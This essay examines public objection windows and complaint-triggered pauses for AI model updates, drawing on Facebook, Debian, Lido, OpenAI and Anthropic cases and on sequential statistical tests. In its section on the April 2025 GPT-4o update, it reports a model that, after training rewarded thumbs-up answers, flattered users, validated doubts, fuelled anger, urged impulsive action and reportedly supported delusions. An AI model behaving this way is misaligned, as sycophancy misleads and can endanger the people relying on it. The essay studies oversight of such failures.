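OpenAI has consulted the public on its specification but gave no one the power to delay a change. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people who could read English, in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects on which people reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking, and scored criteria for judging the answers, including some criteria they wrote themselves.

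The participants never reviewed the Spec itself. OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, so it does not mean that four in five people approve of the Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. OpenAI also chose the prompts.

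Researchers then turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec in two ways. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported those changes. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated version had missed.

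OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, adopting some of the proposed changes for the next release of the Spec, deferring others, and rejecting others on grounds of principle or feasibility. They considered risks not captured by the rankings, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. OpenAI had also decided that it would be less likely to adopt changes to the Spec's highest-authority rules.

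OpenAI collected participants' views before there was a proposal, which reversed the order of notice and comment. It did not go back to ask them whether the proposed changes reflected what they meant. Early input can improve a draft, but it doesn't give people a chance to object to the result. The exercise was also built on sample answers, so it could not have captured the complaint GPT-4o subscribers made that same month about losing the model.

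According to OpenAI's 2026 account of how it revises the Spec, anyone at the company can comment or propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and staff from across the company approve the final version. The public can contribute through feedback forms, published criticism and exercises like the one in 2025. OpenAI reports that public feedback has led to many changes, but it does not describe a fixed comment period, a duty to respond or a waiting period before a change takes effect.

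### Facebook's comment periods and votes

From 2009 to 2012, Facebook gave its users more power than a comment period would, because they could force a vote on changes to its Statement of Rights and Responsibilities and its privacy policy. The scheme covered these legal documents but not the product itself, so it was more like a comment period on a model's specification than one on the model.

Facebook published each proposed change and took comments. If a change drew more than 7,000 substantive comments, users could vote on it, and the result was binding if more than 30% of active users took part, according to DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012). Otherwise the vote was advisory. Changes that drew too few comments went ahead without a vote. *A Democracy called Facebook*, a scholarly account of the scheme, found that two of eleven proposals reached the threshold in three years.

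Both votes took place in 2012. Facebook gave users a week in June to choose between the old and new documents, and had an independent auditor check the count. The Daily Dot reported that 342,632 people voted. The Oxford Internet Institute's *your voice your vote* called that vote a farce, partly because of the 30% rule.

On 21 November 2012 Facebook proposed to abolish the voting system. The proposal drew more than 20,000 comments, enough to force a vote, which ran from 3 to 10 December. *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012), published on behalf of the company, gives the audited result: 589,141 of 668,872 voters, or 88%, wanted to keep the existing documents. Facebook had more than a billion users, so a binding result would have needed about 300 million votes. The company treated the result as advisory and abolished the voting system.

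DW's *Facebook in the firing line* reported Facebook's complaint that the system rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. The complaint had some merit, since by late 2012 the 7,000 comments needed to force a vote represented about seven users in every million, and a short campaign could produce them. But Facebook could have raised that threshold or judged comments by their content. The 30% rule was a much larger flaw, because winning a vote took about 43,000 times as many people as forcing one. Facebook told users about the December vote by email and in their news feeds, and turnout nearly doubled from June but was still less than 0.1%.

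An objection window does not need a minimum turnout. Facebook needed some evidence of broad support because a binding vote would have blocked its decision permanently. An objection that delays an update for 30 days and requires the provider to answer has a much smaller effect, so a good reason from a few people can justify it.

Another weakness of the scheme is that Facebook could use its procedure to abolish it. Any provider that sets up an objection window voluntarily could abolish it the same way. A provider could guard against this by giving an outside body a veto over changes to the window, like the veto the House of Lords still has over bills to prolong a parliament.

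Speed was not the problem. Facebook announced the proposal, took comments and completed the vote in 19 days.

### Who comments, and how to hear them

Open comment periods favour people with the resources to use them. Caputo describes how companies that regularly deal with an agency send in detailed criticisms of its key assumptions, often to prepare for a lawsuit, and the agency's lawyers concentrate on these. A construction company that might sue over an air-quality rule gets attention that children with asthma do not. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, provides some statistical evidence for the general pattern. It found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and that other commenters did not.

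With AI models, the likely equivalents are large customers that build on an API. They have engineers, test suites and contacts at the provider. They would quickly notice an update that broke their software, but would have less reason to object to one that made a hiring tool treat some applicants worse.

Randomly sampled panels are the best way to address this bias, because they don't depend on who has the time or money to write in. OpenAI has shown that a company can recruit 1,000 people across many countries. But a panel of that size will include few people from small groups. If one user in 500 relies on a feature, a random panel of 1,000 will contain about two of them. Panels are therefore better for broad questions, such as how a chatbot should discuss politics, while open comments are more likely to find the few people whom an update hurts badly.

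Caputo also proposes using AI to help ordinary people take part. A chatbot could explain a proposed rule in plain language, cite the agency's evidence, and help people state what they dispute and why. He recognises that an agency could tilt such a tool towards its preferred outcome. The danger would be greater with a model update, because the provider might use its own model to justify the update.

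Another problem is that agencies can receive large numbers of comments, some of them fake. The Federal Communications Commission received millions of fake comments in its 2017 proceeding on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) distinguishes mass comments, which real people send in bulk, from comments written by software and comments submitted under someone else's name. Identical letters from real people are legitimate, but submitting a comment in another person's name may be a crime. Caputo reports that AI-generated comments are already flooding some rulemakings.

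A provider can avoid much of this trouble by sorting comments by argument. Caputo proposes that agencies use AI to group comments by the issue they raise and then answer each group. The agency would count form letters as a sign of public concern without treating each one as separate evidence. Flooding the docket with copies would then achieve little, whether people or machines wrote them, and a sound argument would get an answer even if a machine wrote it. Grouping does not help with false claims of personal experience, which an agency may have no way to check.

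A model provider has an advantage over an agency because it can test some complaints directly. Someone who claims that an update has made answers about medicine worse can attach the prompts, and the provider can run them several times on both versions. An invented complaint would usually fail that check. A person who has lost a tool or a familiar model has no faulty answer to attach, so the provider would have to accept those complaints in another form.

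Grouping comments also saves time, though it may not save enough. The air-quality revision that took three years and drew 700,000 comments ended with a 200-page explanation, although the statute calls for a concise statement. According to Mark and Scher, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a significant rule before the comment period and another 90 after it. With 30 to 60 days for comments, the process can total 210 to 240 days, not counting the time the agency needs to draft the rule and answer the comments.

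A provider would not need White House review, so most of those days would disappear. The length of the answers is harder to control. According to Caputo, agencies document so much because they expect lawsuits, and the threat of a lawsuit also makes them answer at all. A regulator could reduce that pressure by limiting its review to a few questions, such as whether the provider had answered each group of objections and whether its reasons matched its test results. Providers would still do some defensive writing as long as a bad answer could delay a release.

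## Who may object, and how many objections it takes

In the invented health classifier example, a single hospital pharmacist delayed an update. A provider would want to know what entitled her to do that, and whether a competitor could do the same. An objection window therefore needs rules for who counts as affected and how many of them must object.

### Three tests of being affected

An affected group usually means people whom an update treats differently from other users, or who depend on behaviour it removes. This definition excludes people who never use the model but are harmed by how others use it, so they need a separate test. The table applies all three tests to invented cases. No provider or regulator is known to use them.

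| Group | Measured difference in treatment | Dependence on removed behaviour | Harm to people who do not use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers of a small language whose answers get worse | Met, if tests in that language show the decline | Weak: the model still answers, only less well | Met for others who receive the output, such as patients given a badly translated leaflet |
| Disabled users who rely on a retired model | Perhaps not met: the successor may score higher, even for disabled users on average | Met, if they used the old model regularly for something the new one does badly | Not met: they are users |
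| People whom a model describes or imitates | Met only if someone tests prompts about them | Not met: they never used it | Met, if the update makes false descriptions or imitations more likely |

Measured difference is the easiest test to check if someone has written questions in the language concerned, but a short set of questions gives an uncertain result. If the old model gets 80 out of 100 right and the new one gets 70, chance could explain the gap. Chance would be a much less likely explanation for scores of 320 and 280 out of 400. A rule that required objectors to provide statistical proof would exclude groups that lack test questions, however badly the update affected them. It would be fairer to ask speakers of the language for a few dozen examples of bad answers and require the provider, which has both models, to run the larger test.

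People who object because they depend on the old model should provide different evidence. Suppose 2,000 people with impaired speech use an old model because it can interpret the garbled text their dictation software produces. One of them should only have to show that she regularly used the model this way and that its replacement is worse at the task. Her account history would show this use, and she should not have to prove a disability to the company. Subscribers who needed time to move their work off GPT-4o could have met the same test. The test needs a limit, because almost every update removes something that somebody liked. Requiring a minimum period of use before the announcement would help.

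People who don't use the model have no account history and receive no notice. A voice actor may not learn that a chatbot imitates her until a friend sends her a recording. To object, she would have to show that the update makes imitation easier or more common, which she can't do without access to the new version. Even if she could, a delay would protect her only from harm that the update adds. If the current model already imitates her, she needs a right to demand a change, like the right to petition a US agency to amend a rule.

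Meeting any one of the tests should be enough, since each of these groups could fail the other two.

### Who speaks for a group

Individual complaints are the most detailed, because someone whose dictation fails, for example, can attach the prompt. But they come only from people who noticed the problem and knew where to report it. A job applicant rejected by a screening tool may never learn that a model was involved.

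An organisation can collect complaints, pay for tests and keep going after individuals give up. But it can also side with the majority of its members against those whom an update hurts. For example, an association for people with impaired speech might welcome a new model that suits most of them, even though the 2,000 who rely on the old one want it kept.

Whoever decides which organisations to recognise has considerable influence over the result. A provider would be tempted to recognise groups it funds or finds agreeable, so someone else should choose. Recognised organisations could be required to disclose their funding and explain how they consulted the members concerned. Anyone who disagrees with an organisation should still be able to object alone.

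A randomly drawn panel can show whether an association's complaint is widely shared. For a small group, the panel would have to come from that group. This is feasible for speakers of a language, because the provider can see which accounts use it. A panel of 100 speakers would estimate the share of objectors to within about 10 percentage points. No comparable list exists of people with impaired speech or of people whom a model imitates.

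An ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints, could act for people who have not complained. An ombudsman with legal powers could also inspect records that the provider keeps private. However, one office covering several providers might soon fall behind, and an official who both brought objections and ruled on them would have a conflict of interest.

These channels can be combined. Individuals and organisations could file objections, the ombudsman could file for people unlikely to do so themselves, and a separate reviewer could decide which objections justify a delay. A panel takes longer to assemble, so it makes most sense where an organisation and its members disagree.

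### What a percentage does to a small group

A hypothetical chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, including 600,000 who write to it in a small language and 2,000 who rely on a retired model. How many objections each group needs depends heavily on how the threshold is defined.

| Threshold | Speakers of the small language (600,000) | Users of the retired model (2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One reasoned objection | 1 | 1 |
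| A fixed 1,000 objections | 1,000, or 0.17% of the group | 1,000, or half the group |
| 1% of the affected group | 6,000 | 20 |
| 1% of all users | 12 million, or 20 times the group | 12 million, or 6,000 times the group |

If the threshold were 1% of all users, objections from every speaker of the small language would reach only 0.05%. A 0.1% threshold would still require 1.2 million people, twice the size of the group. Even Facebook's last vote drew only a little over half that many people. Objections to a new typeface that mildly irritated everyone, however, might easily reach the threshold. A share of all users measures how widely people dislike a change, but not how badly it hurts any of them.

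Requiring objections from a share of the affected group is fairer, but someone has to define the group and count it. Objectors would want a narrow definition, such as people who use the old model for dictation, while the provider would prefer to count all disabled users. Counting either group might mean collecting health information that people would rather not give. There is no sensible total for people whom a model might imitate.

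Requiring only one reasoned objection, as US direct final rules do, avoids the need to count objections. This threshold suits a short delay, with a separate reviewer screening the reasons given. However, a competitor with a good argument could also use it to delay an update.

### Debian's hold

Debian, a free operating system built by volunteers, lets a low fixed number of its developers suspend a decision. Under Debian's constitution (2022), developers can propose a resolution to override a decision by the project's elected leader or a delegate the leader appointed. The decision is suspended immediately if 2K developers sponsor the resolution and its text asks for a hold. K is 5 or half the square root of the number of developers, whichever is smaller. Debian (2026) counted 1,039 developers for that year's leadership election, so K is 5 and ten sponsors, just under 1% of the developers,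 can impose a hold.

A few objectors can start the delay, but they cannot prolong it by themselves. The developers vote immediately on whether the original decision should stand or wait until the full vote on overriding it. A majority of those voting must agree to prolong the delay. The immediate vote has no quorum, so a low turnout cannot invalidate it.

Developers invoked this rule in October 2008. Joerg Jaspert, a Debian administrator, had announced plans for a new class of non-technical contributor, with lower status than full developers and limited access to the project's resources. The Register (2008) reported that several senior developers accused a self-appointed elite of making backroom decisions. Charles Plessy, a developer, proposed suspending the changes "without judging their validity", because of opposition to how they had been prepared and decided. In *Discussion period*, Neil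 McGovern (2008) listed five supporters, which was enough to open the debate.

By 27 October, five days after Jaspert's announcement, the resolution had the ten sponsors needed for a hold. McGovern (2008) circulated a draft ballot for the immediate vote, which was to run from 2 to 15 November. Jurij Smakov (2008), another developer, was amused that an "immediate" vote had taken days to set up. The vote never took place, because Plessy accepted an amendment that removed the suspension from his resolution.

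Debian's *General Resolution* (2008) records that in the full vote that December, 173 developers preferred further discussion to carrying out the changes, and 88 preferred the reverse. Through the winning option, the developers thanked Jaspert for his ideas, invited the administrators responsible for membership to return with a better proposal, and said that significant changes should wait for consensus or a general vote.

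Ten of the 1,018 developers had thus sponsored an objection that about two-thirds of those expressing a preference turned out to share. That is encouraging for low thresholds, but it is one case. The hold itself was never put to a vote, and the uproar might have stopped the changes without it.

Even so, an AI provider would have trouble copying Debian's timetable. The immediate vote would have ended 19 days after the resolution had its ten sponsors, and the whole dispute took 53 days. Debian also lets only its developers, not its users, sponsor a hold, so the nearest equivalent at an AI company would be a hold sponsored by employees.

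In March 2009 Jaspert, whose plans had prompted the hold, proposed higher thresholds. At the membership level of December 2008, his main version would have raised the number of sponsors required from 10 to 15 for a hold and from 5 to 31 for an ordinary resolution. Debian's *General Resolution* (2009) also records a counter-proposal by another developer, Lucas Nussbaum. He argued that no evidence showed more sponsors would solve the problems with past votes, and that requiring more could make it harder to improve a flawed resolution. The matter was withdrawn before a vote, and the cap of 5 remains.

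### Lido's variable delay

Lido is a service for staking ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Stakers lock up ether to help run the network and receive rewards in return. People who stake through Lido receive a token called stETH, but holders of a different token, LDO, vote on changes to the service. Lido's *Dual Governance 101* describes the resulting tension between LDO holders, who control upgrades, and stETH holders, who bear the risk. Users of an AI model are in a similar position to stETH holders when the provider changes the model.

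Lido's dual governance system lets stETH holders oppose a decision by locking their tokens in a shared account. Locking 1% of the supply delays the decision by at least five days, and the delay rises linearly to 45 days at 10%. If 10% is still locked when the delay ends, Lido cannot carry out decisions covered by the system until those opponents have withdrawn their money. If less than 1% is locked, the wait is three days according to Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance* and four according to the explainer.

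LDO holders adopted the system in 2025. In the preliminary vote that May, recorded in the discussion thread *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, holders of 50.9 million LDO voted in favour and holders of 2 LDO against. An earlier design post, *LDO+stETH dual governance (continuation)*, explains that the system would give stakers a credible way to show they were prepared to leave, and give the two sides a way to negotiate. During the delay, LDO holders can cancel the disputed decision and opponents can take back their tokens.

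A sliding scale could suit model updates. One well-supported objection might delay an update for a week, and evidence that a large part of the affected group shared it might extend the delay to a month. Lido also guards against endless objections with a "cooldown" after a delay, during which pending decisions can go ahead even if opposition remains above 1%. An AI provider would need a similar rule to prevent a series of objectors from blocking an update indefinitely.

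Lido's way of measuring opposition is much less suitable because it counts tokens, so one rich holder can outweigh thousands of small ones. A participant in the LIP-28 thread asked whether a single staker could postpone a useful decision out of dislike. The reply was that locking up 1% of everything staked through Lido is expensive. That expense discourages frivolous objections, but if an AI version counted spending instead of tokens, the largest business customers would hold the power to delay updates.

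The variable delay does not cover treasury management. In emergencies, such as a newly discovered software flaw, four members of a seven-person committee can activate a special mode in which five members can switch off dual governance. The committee's powers were due to expire in June 2026. A proposal in the LIP-28 thread would extend them by a year, partly because AI tools were finding flaws in such software faster.

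Lido has a separate procedure for routine decisions, Easy Track, which is an objection window. According to Lido, a motion passes after 72 hours unless holders of at least 0.5% of all LDO object. However, only LDO holders can object, and their objection defeats the motion instead of delaying it. Blockworks' *Lido Token Transparency Filing* lists both Easy Track and dual governance among Lido's current arrangements.

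Lido argues that dual governance reduces the risk of harmful decisions even if nobody ever triggers it. That is plausible, and the House of Lords may have a similar effect on governments. But this effect is hard to test because nobody can count the proposals that were never made.

### Fake objectors and useful duplicates

Debian and Lido both have protection against fake objectors. Debian's developers are vetted members who sign their votes with cryptographic keys. At Lido, a person who spreads tokens over 100 accounts gains no extra weight. A chatbot with free accounts has neither protection, so one person could meet a fixed threshold of 1,000 objections by creating 1,000 accounts.

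The provider could count only accounts that had used the disputed behaviour before the update was announced. This would easily exclude new fake accounts, but it would also exclude the voice actor, so an organisation or the ombudsman would have to vouch for people like her. If one reasoned objection is enough, creating fake accounts gives no advantage. Competitors could still object under that rule, but they should have to disclose their interest, and the reviewer should judge their evidence by the same standard as anyone else's.

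Duplicate complaints from different people are worth keeping, because they can show how readily a group complains. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses them to study 311, the service through which New Yorkers report problems such as fallen trees. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems, or its residents may seldom report them. The city cannot tell which from the number of reports alone, because it doesn't know about the problems nobody reports.

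Liu and colleagues treated the first report of a problem as proof that it existed. They then counted further reports of it until the city inspected it or worked on it, or until a cut-off date. Dividing that count by the time observed gives the reporting rate. For example, two further reports in ten days give a rate of 0.2 a day. If people report at a steady rate, the first report would have taken five days on average to arrive.

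The New York data covered 223,416 requests about street trees between mid-2017 and mid-2020. Residents of downtown Manhattan reported comparable problems at about three times the rate of residents of Queens. Rates were higher in denser, richer and whiter neighbourhoods, and in those with more college graduates. People also reported more hazardous problems faster, so the number of complaints is some evidence of harm. More than 900,000 reports from Chicago also showed large differences between neighbourhoods.

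Requiring several objections can make such differences worse. Suppose a fault in a chatbot draws an average of three complaints a week from one group, and an equally serious fault draws one a week from another. If complaints arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one complaint within a week is 95% for the first group and 63% for the second. The chance of at least three is 58% and 8%, so a threshold of three turns a threefold difference in reporting into a sevenfold difference in the power to delay an update. This is a strong reason to keep the required number of objections low.

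The evidence comes from reports about trees and streets, and the size of the gap could be quite different for chatbots. The method would also need adapting, because many neighbours can see the same fallen tree, whereas each chatbot user sees only their own conversations. The provider would have to recognise when complaints from separate accounts described the same fault. Duplicate reports also provide no information about faults that nobody has reported, which is where an ombudsman who looks for problems would be most useful.

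### When one group needs the update that another opposes

Suppose a chatbot can imitate any voice from a short recording, and the provider plans an update that will make it refuse to imitate real people. Voice actors want the update immediately, because strangers are using the chatbot to copy their voices. Several hundred people who have lost their speech want to stop the update, because they use the feature to talk in their former voices.

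Both groups have a serious claim. The people who have lost their speech depend on behaviour that the update removes, and the actors are being harmed by a model they don't use. But a power to delay helps only the opponents of a change. If the people who have lost their speech object, the old feature keeps running for 30 days, and the actors can't bring the update forward.

There are good reasons to favour the existing model. People have built their routines around it, and its faults are better known than those of the new version. The provider chooses which updates to make and when, so a right to delay them gives some weight to people the provider overlooked. A mistaken delay lasts 30 days, but a retired model may never be available again.

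However, the existing model also reflects the provider's decisions, perhaps including an earlier update that nobody had a chance to object to. It continues to do harm during the delay. If a criminal uses it to imitate an actor's voice and defraud her family in those 30 days, the later update won't return the money. Favouring existing users also disadvantages people who can't use the current model. Someone whose speech it cannot understand has no history of using it, and may be waiting for the update that would let her start.

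The case against is strong enough that an objection should not automatically delay an update for the full 30 days when another group needs it. Debian's second stage is a better pattern, with a reviewer's quick decision replacing the two-week vote. The actors could reply, and the reviewer would compare what each group stood to lose during the delay, giving the most weight to irreparable losses.

The delay often need not apply to everyone. The provider could introduce the refusal on schedule and let people who have lost their speech keep the old feature for voices they can show are their own. It would have to run two systems and check identities, and some people would try to cheat. If new weights improved answers in one language and worsened them in another, the provider could keep sending requests in the second language to the old model while it considered the objection.

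## Pausing a staged rollout when complaints come in

People often learn how an update affects them only after using it, which is too late for a comment period. A staged rollout lets some of them find out before everyone gets the update. In this common software practice, the provider releases the update to a small share of users, compares them with people who still have the old version, and decides at each stage whether to continue, hold or reverse. If complaints from an affected group could stop the next stage, that group would have a suspensive power. No AI provider is known to allow this, so the evidence comes from software testing, vaccine safety, and updates that AI companies reversed on their own judgement.

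### How a staged rollout works

The first stage of a rollout is often a canary test. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) describe how Netflix uses these tests in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*. A small, randomly chosen share of users is randomly assigned either the new software or a copy of the old. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the two groups points to the software rather than to outside conditions such as a busy evening.

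A chatbot provider might give an update to 1% of users for three days, 10% for four days, half for a week, and then everyone. It would watch error rates, response times, thumbs-down ratings and how often people abandon a conversation. It would set its rules before starting, such as pausing the rollout if ratings fall by more than an agreed amount and reversing it if errors double.

A poor choice of measures can hide a fault. Netflix tracks the delay between pressing play and the video starting. An update can leave the average unchanged while lengthening the longest delays, which hurts people with slow connections most because they already wait longest. Lindon and colleagues therefore compare the whole range of delays in the two groups.

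Engineers also want to catch faults early, so they check the results repeatedly. The usual statistical tests are designed for only one look. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when used once, ten evenly spaced looks at the growing data raise the chance to about 19%. Netflix found its developers checking results repeatedly in this way and turned to sequential tests, which keep the chance of a false alarm below a fixed limit however often anyone looks.

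In an ordinary rollout, the developer chooses what to measure and what counts as a bad result. Letting complaints pause the rollout would take away some of that choice. Users would decide what to report, and a rule fixed in advance would pause the rollout when reports from one group rose well above normal. The developer would have to record which version each complainant was using, count complaints by group, and show the counts to someone outside the company.

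### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it had supported delusions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

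OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company initially assessed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the good results despite these doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

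OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and reliability, as reasons to block a release even when user tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. It also said it would announce small updates, which it had not done this time, and list their known limitations. It did not promise longer rollout stages or a rule for stopping a release in response to complaints.

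A complaint trigger would have stopped almost none of the rollout, because the whole release took about a day. At best it would have brought the reversal forward by a day or two. With a longer first stage, it might have kept the update from most users, but only if people in that stage had complained, and users in the comparison test had mostly seemed pleased. The widespread complaints came after the full release, perhaps partly because people could then compare their experiences. The testers warned earlier, and a rule that let a few of them delay a release for a week would have protected every user.

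### Two later cases at Anthropic

Three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. Users began reporting the problem in early August, but Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company could not easily tell the first reports from the normal variation in feedback. The reports became more frequent and persistent by late August. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had found the causes and put fixes in place by 12 September.

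The company's own tests had missed the problem. *Anthropic*, a blog post on the episode by the software developer Willison, quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. A complaint with the conversation attached is therefore much more useful than a thumbs-down alone.

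The second case concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. LeadDev gives the dates of three changes in 2026. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool respond faster. On 26 March a bug began making the model discard its earlier reasoning in the middle of a session. On 16 April a new system prompt limited the model's text between steps to 25 words, which measurably reduced the quality of its code. The company had resolved all three problems by 20 April, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

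InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the changes reached different users on different schedules, so people reported very different symptoms. A single count of complaints would have mixed these symptoms together. A provider could record which changes each complainant had received, count complaints separately for each change, and stagger the changes so that they did not overlap.

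Counting complaints would not have settled every question, because the lower reasoning setting was a deliberate trade-off. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that Anthropic's Boris Cherny rejected complaints about a lack of transparency, although he said the company would test a higher default for business customers. Anthropic later acknowledged that the change had been a mistake. A trigger could have forced the company to reconsider sooner, because a pause would not have required it to agree first that the users were right.

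### A test for complaints

A sequential test can tell a provider when complaints have risen too far to put down to chance. Suppose it expects *a* complaints a day from a group if the update is harmless and *b* a day if it is harmful. On each day with *x* complaints, it adds this amount to a running score that starts at zero:

*x* ln(*b*/*a*) − (*b* − *a*)

Each day's complaint count changes a running score. If complaints arrive independently at a steady rate (a Poisson process), the day's change measures how much better the count fits a harmful update than a harmless one. The score rises on days with many complaints and falls on days with few. The rollout pauses when the score passes ln(1/alpha), where ln is the natural logarithm and alpha is the highest chance of a false alarm that the provider will accept.

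The threshold rarely flags a harmless update, for the same reason that a gambler in a fair game rarely gets rich. A gambler who starts with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching £1,000. When an update is harmless, the score behaves like the logarithm of that gambler's money. With an alpha of 0.001, the threshold is 6.9, and a harmless update has at most a 0.1% chance of ever passing it, even if the provider checks every day. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops a closely related test for canary releases, in which engineers count errors and failures instead of complaints.

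For the hypothetical chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users, a 1% stage contains 12 million people. A group that makes up 0.5% of users would have 60,000 members in the stage. If people normally send 2 complaints per 10,000 users a day, this group would send 12 a day. A harmful update that doubled the group's rate would raise this to 24 and add an average of 4.6 to the score each day. The score would pass 6.9 after about 1.5 days, so with one check a day, the pause would most often come on the second day.

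A group that makes up 0.01% of users has only 1,200 members in the stage. Together they normally send about one complaint every four days, and about one every two days under the harmful update. The score then rises by 0.09 a day, so it takes about 75 days to trigger a pause.

Watching many groups raises the chance of a false alarm, just as tracking many measures does. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 0.1% across 1,000 groups, the provider has to divide alpha by 1,000, which raises the threshold to 13.8 and doubles both waits.

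| Group's share of users | Members in the 1% stage | Complaints a day, harmless update | Complaints a day, harmful update | Average wait, one group watched | Average wait, 1,000 groups watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 60,000 | 12 | 24 | 1.5 days | 3 days |
| 0.01% | 1,200 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 75 days | 149 days |

These figures assume that the harm looks as the provider expected. A test set up to find a doubling will usually miss a rise of less than about 44%, because the score then tends to fall. A harm that develops slowly also delays the pause. Each normal day lowers the larger group's score by 3.7, so if the harm began after ten normal days, the pause would come more than nine days after it began, instead of 1.5. The provider could reduce this delay by resetting the score to zero whenever it went negative, but would then lose the fixed limit on false alarms.

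When a harm affects every user, even a small stage includes enough people to reveal it quickly. A 1% stage of the GPT-4o update would have included 5 million people. At the same hypothetical complaint rate, a doubling of complaints would have passed the threshold in under half an hour.

### What small groups need

The provider can shorten the wait for a small group by putting more of its members into the first stage. If the first stage included half of the example group's 120,000 members, the pause would take 1.5 days instead of 75.

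Oversampling exposes many more people to a possible harm, but each for a much shorter time, so the total use before the pause is the same, at about 89,000 days. It is therefore worthwhile when harm builds up with use, but not when harm occurs on the first day, because 60,000 people would then face it instead of 1,200. If the provider cannot identify a group from account records, as with disabled users, it would have to ask for volunteers and randomly choose which of them got the update.

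Longer stages are simpler, but 75 days is longer than some models stay in service. Larger stages also help. The small group would need about a week if the stage included 10% of users, and a day and a half if it included half of them. A provider that rushed through the later, larger stages would lose its best chance of hearing from small groups.

It is often better to accept evidence that isn't statistical. A reviewer could hold the next stage because of a single prompt that the new version gets wrong every time and the old version does not. The counting test would then be used mainly for faults that are hard to reproduce, such as a change in tone over long conversations. It can still catch severe harm to a small group. If complaints from the 1,200 people rose tenfold instead of doubling, the test would trigger a pause in about five days.

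### Finding a harmed group from individual reports

Providers will not always know which groups to watch. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports can reveal harms nobody was looking for, but someone has to combine them before anyone can act. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) offer a method for combining reports in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*.

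The method compares a group's share of reports with its share of users. A group that makes up 2% of users and sends 4% of reports has twice its expected share. The method checks many overlapping groups at once, such as women, people over 65, and women over 65, and flags any group whose share of reports exceeds its expected share by a chosen factor.

A group may stand out only because its members report harm more readily, and the method allows for this. Suppose no group files more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per incident of harm. A group that files 1.75 times its expected share of reports must then suffer harm at least 1.4 times (1.75 / 1.25) as often as people in general. The provider has to assume the 1.25 figure because the reports alone aren't enough to estimate it.

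Unlike the complaint score, this method needs no estimate of the normal number of complaints. However, it cannot detect a harm that affects everyone equally, because each group's share stays the same. It could have missed much of the GPT-4o problem, so a provider would want both tests.

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects, and the researchers divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. They replayed the reports in the order they arrived and looked for groups with more than twice their expected share. Their preferred version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later medical studies confirmed that young men faced the highest risk.

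The result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. In 2021, someone would first have had to suspect myocarditis, perhaps from the case studies doctors were publishing. A chatbot provider would face the same problem, because it would have to sort complaints into kinds before counting them.

Their second trial used 2019 data on mortgage applications to three large US lenders. The harm was being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Nobody had collected complaints about these refusals, so the researchers simulated complaints for 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

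In one simulation, the applicants with the healthiest finances complained most. The favoured test, set to look for groups with 1.2 times their expected share of reports, raised an alarm after an average of 638 reports. The groups it flagged first had 1.70 times the average risk of such a refusal. In another simulation, the applicants with the worst finances complained most, although the lenders had more reason to refuse them. The test then raised an alarm after 403 reports, and the flagged groups had 1.65 times the average risk. Raising the required factor from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the number of reports needed to about 16,400 in the first simulation and 4,600 in the second.

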